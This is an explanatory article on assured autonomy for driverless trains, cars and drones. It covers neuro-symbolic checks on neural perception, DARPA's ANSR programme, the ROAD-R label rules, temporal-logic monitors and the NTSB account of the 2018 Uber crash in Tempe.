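# Assured autonomy with neuro-symbolic perception in transport and critical infrastructure

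## Neural perception, symbolic checks and what assurance means

Assured autonomy is the branch of engineering concerned with machines that act without a human operator and must come with evidence of their safety. Examples include driverless cars, trains and drones, as well as automated substations and water plants. These machines commonly depend on neural perception, in which neural networks turn data from cameras, radar or LiDAR (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects with their positions and classes. The networks learn from examples, not from a written description of what a van looks like, so nobody can confirm by reading the program that it will detect every van.

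Neuro-symbolic perception is one response to this difficulty. It combines the networks with explicit symbols and reasoning over them, so that a program can test a claim such as "there is a van on the track" against rules, physics or a second sensor. How much confidence such tests justify is still disputed.

### From the sensor to the brakes

In a typical design, data pass through a chain of components. A sensor delivers raw measurements, such as a camera image and a LiDAR point cloud. A detector, which is a neural network, finds objects and assigns each a class, a position and usually a confidence score. A world model combines these detections over time to estimate each object's position and motion. A planner uses these estimates to decide what the vehicle should do next, and a controller carries out the plan through the motor and brakes. Each component uses the previous one's output, even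 if it is wrong, unless an engineer adds a check. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, observe that industrial teams usually design and tune such modules independently, and that errors then spread down the chain with no formal guarantee on the behaviour of the whole system.

An illustrative example, with round figures that come from no real railway, shows how little error the chain can absorb. A driverless train approaches a level crossing at 40 km/h. Its brakes slow it by 0.7 m/s², and 1.5 seconds pass between the moment an obstacle comes into the camera's view and the moment the brakes take hold. A van stands on the track 110 m ahead. Behind the van, 130 m from the train, stands a truck. The stopping distance works out as follows:

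- Speed: 40 ÷ 3.6 = 11.11 m/s
- Distance covered during the delay: 11.11 × 1.5 = 16.7 m
- Braking distance, v²/2a: 11.11² ÷ (2 × 0.7) = 88.2 m
- Total: 16.7 + 88.2 = 104.9 m, or about 105 m

The train therefore stops about 5 m short of the van if the perception system detects the van immediately. At 11 m/s, a half-second delay in detection would use up that margin.

Perception can fail here by missing an object, inventing one, misclassifying it, misplacing it or reporting it late. If the detector misses the van and nothing else triggers the brakes, the train hits it at 40 km/h. If the detector misclassifies the van, it might list it as a sheet of plastic, and a planner that ignores plastic does not brake for it. If the detector reports the van one second late, the train travels another 11.1 m before braking, which is 6 m more than it has to spare, and hits the van at about 10 km/h.

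The software can also misplace the van. The van and the truck overlap in the camera image, and if the software takes the van's range from the truck's surface, it places the van at 130 m in the world model. The train then appears to have 25 m to spare. If the planner uses up that distance before braking, the train is 20 m short of the track it needs to stop and hits the van at √(2 × 0.7 × 20) = 5.3 m/s, or 19 km/h. Detecting a van that isn't there causes a delay but no collision. However, an operator whose trains stop for false detections every day will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive, which would make it miss more real vans.

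Misplacement is a practical problem. *NEUSIS* (Cai, Rojas Cardenas and colleagues, 2024) describes a drone system that searches a simulated suburb for particular cars, and compares two ways of turning a detection in a flat image into a position in space. Results over whole missions were scored with F1, which runs here from 0 to 100 and is lowered by both false reports and missed objects. With the same detector, the system scored 5.39 when it used the depth at the centre of the box drawn around the car, and 25.28 when it averaged the position over the whole cloud of points belonging to the car.

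### Symbols, predicates and rules

In this field, a symbol is a discrete token, such as "van_1" or "track", that stands for a thing or a category and that a program can handle by rule. The numbers inside a neural network are not symbols, since in general no single one of them stands for the van. Engineers call the link between a symbol and what it stands for its grounding. A predicate is a statement about objects that is true or false, such as "van_1 is on the track". Someone has to define exactly when it is true, for instance when the van's outline on the ground overlaps the strip that the train will sweep.

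*Simulation-based Scenario Generation for Robust Hybrid AI for Autonomy* (Keno, Pioch and colleagues, 2024) gives working definitions of this kind for drone missions. NEXT_TO holds when two objects are less than a set number of metres apart with nothing blocking the line of sight between them. RIGHT_OF holds when the line of sight to the related object lies at approximately 270 degrees, measured counterclockwise in the target's own frame, so that a garage can be to the right of a parked car. Because the angle is approximate, a garage at 268 degrees plainly counts and one at 200 degrees plainly does not, but a designer must pick the angle at which the predicate flips from true to false.

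A symbolic check tests perception output against explicit rules. In Cai and colleagues' drone system, the world model discards any car that the detector has placed high above the ground or inside a wall. This keeps impossible detections from reaching the planner, which may be enough even though it does not repair the network. However, such a check catches only some errors. It would reject a van floating above the rails, but not a van placed at 130 m when it is actually at 110 m, because both positions are physically possible. If the detector misses the van, there is no symbol to test unless an earlier image or another sensor supplies one.

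Checking the finished output is only one way to use symbolic methods. Chiatti and colleagues arrange the options on a scale. At the weak end, developers train networks without any stated requirement and can only test them from outside. Further along, developers turn requirements into constraints on training, or add a "shield" layer that assigns zero probability to any output that would break a rule. At the strong end, the network satisfies the requirement by design. Chiatti and colleagues also warn that guarantees for deep networks often rest on simplifying assumptions or require a great deal of computation.

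Symbolic reasoning need not add much delay. *NEUROSYMLAND* (Qian, Yang et al., 2026) describes a drone that judges landing sites by building a graph of the objects in view and their relations, then testing each candidate site for flatness, clearance from obstacles and spatial consistency. Perception and building the graph took most of the running time, and the reasoning took only a small fraction. This is encouraging for a train with half a second available, though the relevant delay is that of the whole chain.

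### Assurance, accuracy and trust

Accuracy is the share of correct outputs on a set of test cases, and it depends heavily on what the tester counts. The baseline that Cai and colleagues tried to beat found 29.58% of its target cars, yet its F1 score over whole missions was 4.40. The two figures differ so much because a target counted as found if a single report landed within 5 m of it, no matter how many false reports surrounded that one. Even a well-measured accuracy figure leaves out what the vehicle does after an error. A detector that finds 99 vans in 100 may be good enough for a train that has another way to detect the missed van, but inadequate without one.

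Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification suits the world in which the system will work. The stopping calculation above is a small piece of verification. It shows that the train stops within 105 m, given 0.7 m/s² and 1.5 seconds. Validation would check whether the brakes deliver 0.7 m/s² on wet rails. If they deliver only 0.6 m/s², the train needs nearly 120 m and hits the van, even though the calculation is correct.

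People may trust a system with or without good reason. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds research for the US military. Its call for research proposals, *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (2022), informally defines trust as confidence in a system's "ability to perform an underspecified task". Trust in this sense differs from verification, which needs a specification.

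Assurance means justifying such confidence with evidence that others can inspect. Engineers usually present that evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In the ANSR call, DARPA asks researchers to establish formally that a system satisfies its specifications and, where they cannot analyse all of its behaviour, to characterise the remaining risk for its operators. Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, a presentation of a newer DARPA programme, defines assurance more narrowly as verifiability with strong explainability, which automated proofs in logic are to provide. The broader definition seems better for perception, because a valid proof that a train may proceed can rest on a detector's mistaken output that the track is clear.

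### DARPA's argument for adding symbols

ANSR grew out of the shortcomings of an earlier DARPA programme, Assured Autonomy, which dealt with vehicles and other physical systems that contain learned components. According to the 2022 call, that programme produced verification tools that explore a system's behaviour using formal methods and simulation, monitors that detect when a learned component departs from its expected inputs or behaviour, recovery strategies, and a framework for assurance cases. For example, *Leveraging Symbolic Representations for Safe and Assured Learning*, by the contractor Galois, describes a plan to build a symbolic model of a neural network and its surroundings, generate tests from that model, and reassess the level of assurance during operation whenever a design assumption fails.

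DARPA grants that these tools speed up the discovery of defects, but objects that engineers can repair a defective network only by retraining it, which may neither remove the defect nor help the network cope with new situations. Engineers can also leave the defect in place and rely on a monitor that hands control to a simpler fallback controller. According to DARPA, this keeps the vehicle safe, but a brittle network triggers the fallback so often that the vehicle no longer accomplishes its mission.

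DARPA argues that monitored networks are safe but not very useful, and that the remedy is perception that fails less often. The argument applies less strongly to railways, because a train can usually stop and wait, while a surveillance drone over a hostile city cannot. Even so, a train that stopped at every second crossing would soon be taken out of service.

Symbols could help with two weaknesses that DARPA hypothesizes are partly responsible for neural networks' failures. Networks cannot incorporate background knowledge, and they treat each data set as unrelated to the others. Successive real-world observations usually have a common cause. If a van fills part of one image and is missing from the next, a tenth of a second later, it has almost certainly not left the crossing, and a system that represents vans as lasting objects can use that fact. DARPA does not propose returning to rules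 alone, because rule-based systems handle uncertain, high-dimensional sensor data badly and their rules don't cover unforeseen situations. The call's example is Cyc, a knowledge base with tens of millions of rules that is still inadequate for many real tasks.

The evidence behind the hypothesis was thin in 2022. The call cites one study in which a learning system with symbolic policies avoided crashes in an unfamiliar environment, and another in which symbolic reasoning corrected a network's estimates of object positions and orientations, with accuracy 30 to 40% above the baseline in several cases. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, the project page of a participating team at Vanderbilt University, acknowledges that nobody has yet backed the general claims with "convincing, scaled examples". Later results from outside the programme are mixed. In *On the Promise for Assurance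 of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*, Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested one neuro-symbolic software library on image and audio tasks. They found an advantage on tasks that involved defined arithmetic operations and had high-dimensional inputs, but not on all tasks.

There is also disagreement about where the symbolic parts belong. ANSR asked for deep integration, with symbolic and neural parts correcting each other during training and use. On the page for its newer programme, *CLARA*, DARPA says that industry mostly tacks reasoning components onto a learned model and that such systems typically have weak assurance. By this standard, an output check like the flying-car rule is tacked on. But engineers can verify a small, separate rule without understanding the network, which is much harder once the two have been trained together.

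### The programme's targets and its published results

DARPA calls a system trustworthy if it meets three conditions:

- It is robust to perturbations, both adversarial ones and those that knowledge of the domain suggests.
- An assurance framework supports it, by creating and analysing varied evidence for assessments of safety and risk.
- It is predictable with respect to some specification and models of "fitness".

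Accuracy is one of the programme's goals but not part of the definition. DARPA expected the best existing methods to recognise about 60% of objects in video, given a moderate amount of training data, and asked for an order-of-magnitude improvement over baselines. This presumably means a tenfold reduction in errors, since accuracy cannot rise tenfold from 60%.

The call provides for a red team to test the claims by attacking the systems and the assurance arguments made for them. The red team alters the scenes on which developers trained their systems, for instance by changing the types of objects or how they move, and measures the loss of performance. The target is a loss below 5%. At the level crossing, the red team could replace the van with a horse trailer or make the van roll slowly, and detection should hardly suffer. A small loss does not prove safety on its own, because a detector that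 performs badly on both the original and altered scenes also loses little.

DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) names the teams, including SRI International, Vanderbilt, Monash University and Collins Aerospace, with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as evaluator. The plan runs from simulation to a live exercise in which a drone surveys a site without human help. The three phases total 48 months and, based on the call's planning date of January 2023, would end in early 2027. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), drawing on Pentagon documents, gives the budget as $9.62 million for fiscal year 2023, $14 million for 2024, $19 million for 2025 and $4 million for 2026. The analyst attributes the drop to an administrative realignment and, probably, to the programme nearing completion.

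Published results are sparse. DARPA's programme home page, *ANSR*, and SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*, which describes a $5.4 million project, both restate the argument and list no results. No red-team score or figure to compare with the 5% target has been found, though conference papers or unreleased reports may contain them. Keno and colleagues describe the simulator that the teams used for an interim evaluation, with more than 9,000 scenario variations covering snow, fog, dust, wind, foliage and camera noise, but do not report any team's performance.

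That leaves the Monash drone system as the main published measurement. Cai and colleagues report that it found 61.82% of its targets within the five-minute limit, about twice the baseline's share. The system's world model applies the physical rules and combines detections over time. Adding it raised the success rate from 40.27% to 61.82% with the team's own planner, but only from 36.17% to 36.32% with the baseline's planner. The team's planner flew routes that showed each car from more directions, which probably gave the world model better detections to combine. The best run also seems to have used an object tracker that the run without a world model lacked, and the tracker may account for part of the gain.

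A version that applied the rules without combining detections over time still reached 59.78%, which suggests that simple rules like these can contribute a good deal. But these results came from simulation, and the team gave the world model a correct map of every wall, tree and road before the flight. A railway could come fairly close to supplying such a map of its own line, though the map would not show the van.

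## Logical rules for what a detector reports, in one image and over time

The Monash team's rules dealt with where a car could be. Engineers can also write logical rules about which labels can be true of the same object. For example, a traffic light cannot be red and green at once, and a pedestrian cannot be a bus. They can then check the detector's labels for every image against these rules. They can also write rules about how a scene may change from one image to the next, which catch some errors that no single image reveals.

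### Three ways to impose a rule on one image

A detector that scores each label separately, from 0 to 1, can break the rule "a van is a vehicle". For example, it might give the object on the level crossing 0.8 for "van" and 0.3 for "vehicle". If the software passes on only labels that score above 0.5, the planner receives "van" without "vehicle", and the train does not brake if the planner's braking rule mentions only vehicles.

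Engineers can discourage this during training. Training software adjusts a network step by step to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, and engineers can add a penalty to the loss for breaking the rule. The penalty has to vary smoothly with the scores, since a bare "broken" or "not broken" gives no hint of which small adjustment would help. One common choice treats the two scores as independent probabilities. The rule fails only if the object is a van and is not a vehicle:

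- Probability that the rule fails: 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.56
- Probability that it holds: 1 − 0.56 = 0.44
- Penalty: −ln 0.44 = 0.82

Training can reduce this penalty by raising the "vehicle" score or lowering the "van" score, and here a small change to either has almost the same effect. The rule does not determine which score is wrong. If the object is a real van, "vehicle" should rise, but if it is a picture of a van on a billboard, "van" should fall. When an image has a human label, the label determines which score to change.

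The assumption of independence also means that training pushes the network towards a certainty that the image may not justify. Scores of 0.8 for both "van" and "vehicle" look consistent, but the formula gives the rule a probability of only 0.84, which results in a penalty of 0.17. The penalty disappears only when "van" falls to 0 or "vehicle" rises to 1.

An output layer can make the violation impossible for any image. It is a fixed calculation at the end of the network that adjusts the raw scores to obey the rule. It can, for example, replace the "vehicle" score with the larger of the two scores, which raises it from 0.3 to 0.8. However, the designer has then decided in advance to keep the "van" score whenever the two conflict, so if 0.8 was the mistake, the layer copies it into "vehicle". Lowering "van" to 0.3 would also satisfy the rule, but neither label would then pass the threshold,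 and the object would be missing from the planner's list. Raising "vehicle" is therefore clearly the safer choice at a level crossing.

The shield layers that Chiatti and colleagues describe divide the correction between the two scores. If the scores are independent probabilities, they give each combination of labels a probability. The shield sets the forbidden combination to zero and, in the simplest version, rescales the others so that they add up to 1:

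| Combination | Before the shield | After the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Van and vehicle | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Van, not vehicle | 0.56 | 0 |
| Vehicle, not van | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Neither | 0.14 | 0.32 |

"Vehicle" now has a total probability of 0.68 and "van" 0.55. Both still pass the threshold, though "van" only just.

The third option is to leave the network unchanged and check its output afterwards. This works even when a supplier keeps the network's internals secret. The check can correct the labels, reject the detection or raise an alarm. Rejection is dangerous at the crossing because it removes a real van from the world model when only its labels are wrong. An alarm keeps the van in the model and flags its description as unreliable to the rest of the system.

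Whichever method engineers choose, the rule tests only whether the scores are consistent. Scores of 0.1 for both labels satisfy it even when a van is on the track. A network can also satisfy every rule while attaching its labels to the wrong concepts.

### The ROAD-R driving dataset

Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, measured how often detectors break such rules on real roads. They started from ROAD, 22 driving videos of about eight minutes each, in which annotators had drawn boxes around road users and traffic lights. Each box carries some of 41 labels, of which 10 name the kind of agent (a van is a "medium vehicle"), 19 describe what it is doing and 12 give its location.

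The team wrote 243 rules for these labels. Of these, 214 each forbid a pair of labels, such as red and green on the same traffic light. Two require every box to have an agent and every agent except a traffic light to have a location. The remaining 27 limit which agents can do what, as in "only pedestrians and cyclists can wait to cross". Together the rules permit 4,985,868 combinations of labels out of about 2.2 trillion, or roughly one in 440,000.

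Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that every human label in the dataset obeyed. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings", because real pedestrians don't always do so. They also had to drop the rule that nothing can move towards and away from the vehicle at the same time. That rule is true, but some of the human labels were wrong and broke it.

Conversely, a rule can fit the labels but be false on the road. The final list includes "a cyclist cannot brake". No cyclist in the videos has the "braking" label, probably because its description mentions lit brake lights. A car that enforced this rule would have to drop either "cyclist" or "braking" when a cyclist slowed down ahead.

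The team trained six detectors that were then among the best available, without giving them the rules. Each broke at least one rule in more than 90% of its predictions, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. At a threshold of 0.9, the share reached 99%. The most accurate detector at the looser accuracy standard broke the rules more often than the least accurate one, so better accuracy did not bring better consistency.

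These percentages probably exaggerate how often the detectors contradicted themselves. At a high threshold few labels pass, and a box with no labels breaks two rules, the ones that require an agent and a location. The average prediction also broke about two rules, so many of the violations may come from missing labels rather than contradictory ones. But all six detectors did contradict themselves, each reporting at least one traffic light as both red and green.

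### What enforcing the rules changed

For the training penalty, Giunchiglia and colleagues used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. They tried three standard formulas, known as t-norms, for combining such degrees. Applied to the van example, where "not a van" has degree 0.2 and "vehicle" has degree 0.3, the formulas differ as follows:

- Product: the rule holds to degree 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.44, the same as with independent probabilities.
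- Gödel: the rule holds to the larger of the two degrees, 0.3.
- Łukasiewicz: the rule holds to their sum, 0.5, with an upper limit of 1.

The penalty is 1 minus this degree, summed over all the rules and multiplied by a weight. The formula affects which score training corrects, even though it reflects no evidence about the object. With Gödel's formula, only a change to the "vehicle" score reduces the penalty at first, because only the larger degree counts. With Łukasiewicz's, both scores affect the penalty equally.

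The team corrected predictions afterwards with a solver, a program that searches for the set of label changes that satisfies all the rules with the lowest total penalty. No known method solves every case of this problem quickly, but with 41 labels the solver took at most about a millisecond. In the simplest version, every change carries the same penalty, so the solver changes as few labels as possible. A refined version raises the penalty for changing a label if the detector is usually accurate on that label and confident in this case.

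In the van example, the refined version starts with a confidence of 0.8 in "van" and 0.7 that the object is not a vehicle. If the detector is equally accurate on both labels, say 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for removing "van" and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 for adding "vehicle", so the solver adds "vehicle". If its accuracy is instead 0.3 on vans and 0.6 on vehicles, the penalty is 0.24 for removing "van" and 0.42 for adding "vehicle", so the solver removes "van" and the object on the track has neither label. The penalties reflect how likely each label is to be wrong, but not how dangerous the change would be.

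The team measured accuracy with mean average precision, which runs here from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding true cases of each label without false reports. A detected box counts only if it overlaps the annotated one sufficiently. Overlap is the area that the boxes share, divided by the total area that they cover. The most accurate of the six detectors at an overlap of 0.5, RCGRU, gave these results, with the Łukasiewicz formula as the penalty:

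| Version of RCGRU | Accuracy at overlap 0.5 | Accuracy at overlap 0.75 | Always obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 30.78 | 15.98 | No |
| Training penalty | 31.78 | 17.26 | No |
| Correction with the fewest changes | 30.56 | 15.97 | Yes |
| Correction weighted by reliability | 30.78 | 16.03 | Yes |
| Penalty and weighted correction | 31.81 | 17.27 | Yes |

The penalty raised accuracy by about a point, but Giunchiglia and colleagues found no significant reduction in rule-breaking predictions. The correction removed every violation while hardly changing accuracy. An engineer who needs a guarantee that predictions follow the rules therefore has to constrain the output. Changing as few labels as possible made all six detectors slightly worse, which confirms that a rule alone does not reliably identify which label is wrong.

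The gains in accuracy are fragile. With the Gödel penalty, the same detector's accuracy fell to 29.57. The team reports that at least one version with rules always beat the original detector, but it tried nine versions of each detector. For one detector, at an overlap of 0.75, the best of the nine raised accuracy only from 16.64 to 16.69.

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the memory the penalties need and make them more useful. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, a 2024 follow-up, applies fuzzy penalties to the same labels. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) report in their survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, that storing the rules more compactly cut the memory needed for such penalties from over 100 GiB to under 25 GiB. This works because an average ROAD-R rule mentions fewer than three of the 41 labels,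 so a full table of rules and labels is nearly empty. With human labels for only 20% of the data, the Gödel penalty improved mean average precision by up to 3.95%. Rules plausibly help more when labels are scarce because software can calculate the penalty from the network's own scores, without a human label.

The survey also describes MOD-CL, which extends an ordinary object detector to give each box several labels and adds a penalty for broken rules. This improved both precision and recall. Another method in the survey reports a set of possible labels instead of one, and removes unlikely ones using a graph of which agents, actions and locations go together. On ROAD and a larger successor, this shrank the sets by up to 80% and raised their consistency by up to 30%. The sets still contained the true label as often as the designers had specified.

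Rules can also make a network harder to fool. The survey describes an experiment on German traffic signs in which a program derived rules about shape and colour, and the developers penalised the network during training for breaking them. The resulting network did much better than an ordinary one on images that an attacker had subtly altered, and about as well on normal images. The rules help because altering a few pixels does not easily hide the red colour and octagonal shape that identify a stop sign. However, these results measure average performance on known kinds of attack, and do not guarantee that the network will identify any particular sign correctly.

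### Writing rules about time

Each of these rules applies to a single moment, so a detector could report a van in one image, a pedestrian in the next and nothing in the third without breaking any of them. Engineers forbid such sequences using temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold always, eventually or until something else happens. Much of its use in automated driving has been to write traffic law in a form that software can check, but it can also describe how perception should behave.

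Consider the rule that an object seen clearly in the middle of the view may not vanish or change class in the next frame. In notation close to that used by researchers, it reads:

□ ∀a@x ( clear(a) ∧ mid(a) → ○ ∃b ( b = a ∧ C(b) = C(a) ) )

The symbols have the following meanings:

- □ means "always", so that the rest must hold in every frame.
- ∀a@x means "for every object a in this frame". The letter x stores the moment, so that the rule can refer back to a's class at that time.
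- clear(a) ∧ mid(a) means that a is clear and in mid-view. An engineer must define both, for instance as a confidence above 0.7 and a box centred in the middle half of the image.
- → means "if the first part is true, the second must be too".
- ○ means "in the next frame". If the recording ends here, the rule counts as satisfied.
- ∃b ( b = a ∧ C(b) = C(a) ) means that some object b has the same identity as a and the same class.

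The rule is limited to the middle of the view because objects can legitimately leave the picture at its edges. It still has exceptions, since a truck can hide a van in mid-view and a cyclist who dismounts becomes a pedestrian.

Older temporal logics for engineering describe quantities such as speed and distance, which makes it awkward to refer to whichever objects are in a frame. Timed Quality Temporal Logic, which Dokhanchi and colleagues introduced in 2018, was designed to refer to each detected object, its class and its confidence, and to compare these at different times. However, it cannot describe space, so it cannot express the requirement that an object's box overlap its earlier position.

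*Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues, 2022) added this with Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic (STPL). STPL treats each box as a set of points and can calculate the intersection and union of boxes and the size of the result. An engineer can then forbid objects from "teleporting" between frames, or require every three-dimensional box to contain at least one LiDAR point. Both tests need only the system's own output, which is useful because a vehicle on the road has no human labels to compare with.

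The logic can also allow some tolerance. Under one of the 15 requirements that Hekmatnejad and colleagues formalise, the system has one second to assign a class to a new object, and the class must then stay the same until the object disappears. They suggest that developers who find this too strict could require the right class in four frames out of five. Under another requirement, confidence in an object must not drop by more than a tenth within two seconds, unless the camera's frame rate has fallen below 10 frames per second.

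### How a monitor evaluates a rule

A runtime monitor checks stated conditions while a system operates. The STPL software works on a similar principle, but offline, on complete recordings. The program goes through the frames and tests whether each object is clear and in mid-view. If so, it searches the next frame for an object with the same identity and class. If any search fails, the whole rule is false.

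Hekmatnejad and colleagues demonstrate this on six frames from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings. A neural network supplied the classes and boxes, and the team assigned the identity numbers by hand. Object 2 has the following history:

| Frame | Time (s) | Class | Confidence | Left and right edges (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | Cyclist | 0.75 | 479–690 |
| 1 | 0.04 | Cyclist | 0.57 | 493–699 |
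| 2 | 0.08 | Pedestrian | 0.65 | 511–724 |
| 3 | 0.12 | Cyclist | 0.59 | 493–705 |
| 4 | 0.16 | Pedestrian | 0.80 | 551–658 |
| 5 | 0.20 | Cyclist | 0.62 | 506–695 |

The recording fails the team's requirement of a stable class because the cyclist becomes a pedestrian in frame 2. The box keeps its place and size, so this is a real error by the network. When the class next changes to "pedestrian", in frame 4, however, the box shrinks to half its width and closely matches a pedestrian numbered 3 in the previous frame. The network had apparently drawn two boxes around the same rider, one as a cyclist and one as a pedestrian. In frame 4 the cyclist's box disappeared, and the pedestrian's box took over the cyclist's number.

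With a confidence threshold of 0.7, the mid-view rule above produces two alarms on this recording, and the object numbering causes both. Pedestrian 3 seems to vanish after frame 3, and object 2 seems to turn from a pedestrian into a cyclist after frame 4. The rule misses the real change in frame 2 because the network's confidence was too low for the object to count as clear.

Hekmatnejad and colleagues acknowledge that their simplest formulas depend on correct identity numbers, and offer an alternative that checks for an overlapping box of the same class. On this recording, that version produces no alarms with a threshold of 0.7 and three with a threshold of 0.5. Each of the three corresponds to a real change in the network's output. The threshold that defines "clear" therefore determines which errors a monitor finds, and six frames are far too few to choose it well.

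The team also found inconsistencies in the human labels of public driving datasets, including KITTI. The method can therefore help check the labels that developers use to train and test detectors. These inconsistencies also mean that a broken rule does not necessarily mean the network is faulty.

In general, the time needed to check an STPL formula can grow extremely fast with the formula's length. Hekmatnejad and colleagues identify a simpler class of formulas for which it grows much more slowly. The mid-view rule belongs to this class because it stores only one moment. Their experiments indicate that many complex rules can also be checked on recordings in a practical amount of time.

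Rules that compare frames also delay the alarm, because the vehicle has to wait for later frames. At 25 frames per second, the mid-view rule produces its result 0.04 seconds later, by which time the train in the earlier example has travelled less than half a metre. If a rule allows a second for classification, the train may travel 11 m before the alarm, more than double its 5 m margin. A rule about change also cannot catch an error that is the same in every frame, such as a van that the detector always misses or always labels as a sheet of plastic.

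### The 2018 collision in Tempe

Hekmatnejad and colleagues cite a fatal collision as a reason for temporal rules on what a detector reports. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle that was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her, but its software had not classified her consistently.

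The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what the software had reported. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other, from LiDAR | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the left lane |
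| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's path |

The changes mattered because the software normally predicted an object's movement from its previous positions and a goal that depended on its class. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to continue along that lane. An object classified as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, so it repeatedly lost the evidence that Herzberg was walking towards the car's lane.

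Rules about single images would not have helped much, because "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" are each consistent on their own. ROAD-R does have a rule that anything pushing an object is a pedestrian, and its examples of pushed objects include bicycles. But a detector would first have had to recognise the pushing, and Uber's software had no class for that.

A rule against changing class would very likely have been broken in time. The strict version fails 5.2 seconds before impact, when "vehicle" becomes "other". However, that was the LiDAR's first detection of her, and a tracker that treated it as a new object would delay the failure to 4.2 seconds, when "other" becomes "vehicle". If "other" also means that this new object has no class yet, the version that allows a second for classification tolerates the change at 4.2 seconds, and fails when the alternation begins at about 3.8 seconds.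 The car's software limited braking to 7 m/s² and limited how fast the braking could build up to 5 m/s³. Within those limits, the stopping distance works out roughly as follows:

- Speed: 45 mph = 20.1 m/s
- Distance while braking builds up, over 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 s: 25.9 m, after which the speed is 15.2 m/s
- Distance under full braking: 15.2² ÷ (2 × 7) = 16.5 m
- Total: about 42 m

At constant speed, the car was about 76 m away 3.8 seconds before impact. It could have spent 1.7 seconds confirming the alarm and still stopped in time. At 2.6 seconds it was 52 m away, which left half a second to confirm the alarm. At 1.5 seconds it was 30 m away and could no longer stop within its limits, though braking would still have reduced the collision speed.

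This calculation assumes that the rule applied to her and that the car would have braked when the rule was violated, but neither is certain. The published sequence contains no confidence scores, and a rule restricted to objects seen clearly might have excluded an object the software could not classify. If the tracker had given her a new identity with each new class, a rule about class alone would have missed the change, although the mid-view rule's clause about vanishing could have caught it.

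Braking is a more serious difficulty, because a change of class shows only that the label is unreliable, not that anything is in the car's way. The KITTI recording contains several such changes in a fifth of a second, with no collision imminent, and a car that braked hard at each one would endanger the traffic behind it. Uber had already had this problem with false alarms, so its software suppressed planned braking for one second after detecting an emergency, while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over.

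It would have been better to keep the object's earlier positions when its class changed. A person walking at an ordinary pace of 1.4 m/s covers 3.6 m between 5.2 and 2.6 seconds before impact, which is most of the width of one of the road's lanes. Comparing this movement with the prediction "static" would have exposed the error without having to identify the object as a vehicle, a bicycle or a person. It would also have let the planner respond to an object moving sideways towards the car's lane.

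Uber changed its software to take account of an object's tracking history. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This fits the timing above, but it is Uber's claim about its own software in a case it already knew in detail, and the company had made many other changes at the same time.

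The perception error was only one of the causes of the crash. The NTSB found that the operator had been streaming a television show and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. The software calculated that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, but its designers had ruled out emergency braking when it could make a crash less severe but not prevent it. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture, its weak supervision of operators and its decision to remove the second operator from the car. An alarm about inconsistent labels would have saved Herzberg only if the designers had also given the car a safe way to respond to it.

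## Scene graphs and agreement between sensors

Rules about labels and how they change do not detect when the LiDAR software places a van too far away in every frame. The train needs a second measurement of the same scene to catch this error. Many driverless vehicles have one because they carry cameras as well as LiDAR or radar. However, the measurements are hard to compare because LiDAR measures distance directly, while a single camera image shows only each object's direction and apparent size.

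A scene graph puts both measurements into a common form. Its nodes are detected objects and its edges are relations between them, such as "the van is in front of the truck". *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) proposes building one graph from each sensor's data and looking for contradictions between the graphs. The design is called NeuSPaPer, short for "neuro-symbolic paradigm for perception".

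### How a displaced van passes the usual match

Driving software commonly combines camera and LiDAR detections by matching boxes:

1. One detector draws a flat box around each object in the image, and another draws a three-dimensional box around each object in the LiDAR point cloud.
2. The software projects each LiDAR box into the image, which means calculating the part of the picture that it would cover.
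3. It measures the overlap between every projected box and every camera box, as in the ROAD-R tests.
4. It pairs the boxes to give the greatest total overlap and rejects any pair whose overlap is too small.

This exposes a van that is too far to the left or right. It works much less well for errors in distance, because a box that moves straight away from the camera stays in the same part of the image. The box does look smaller as it moves away, so moving it from 110 m to 150 m at a constant size would reduce its overlap with the original to (110 ÷ 150)² = 0.54. But if the box is also 36% larger in each dimension, it covers the same pixels as before.

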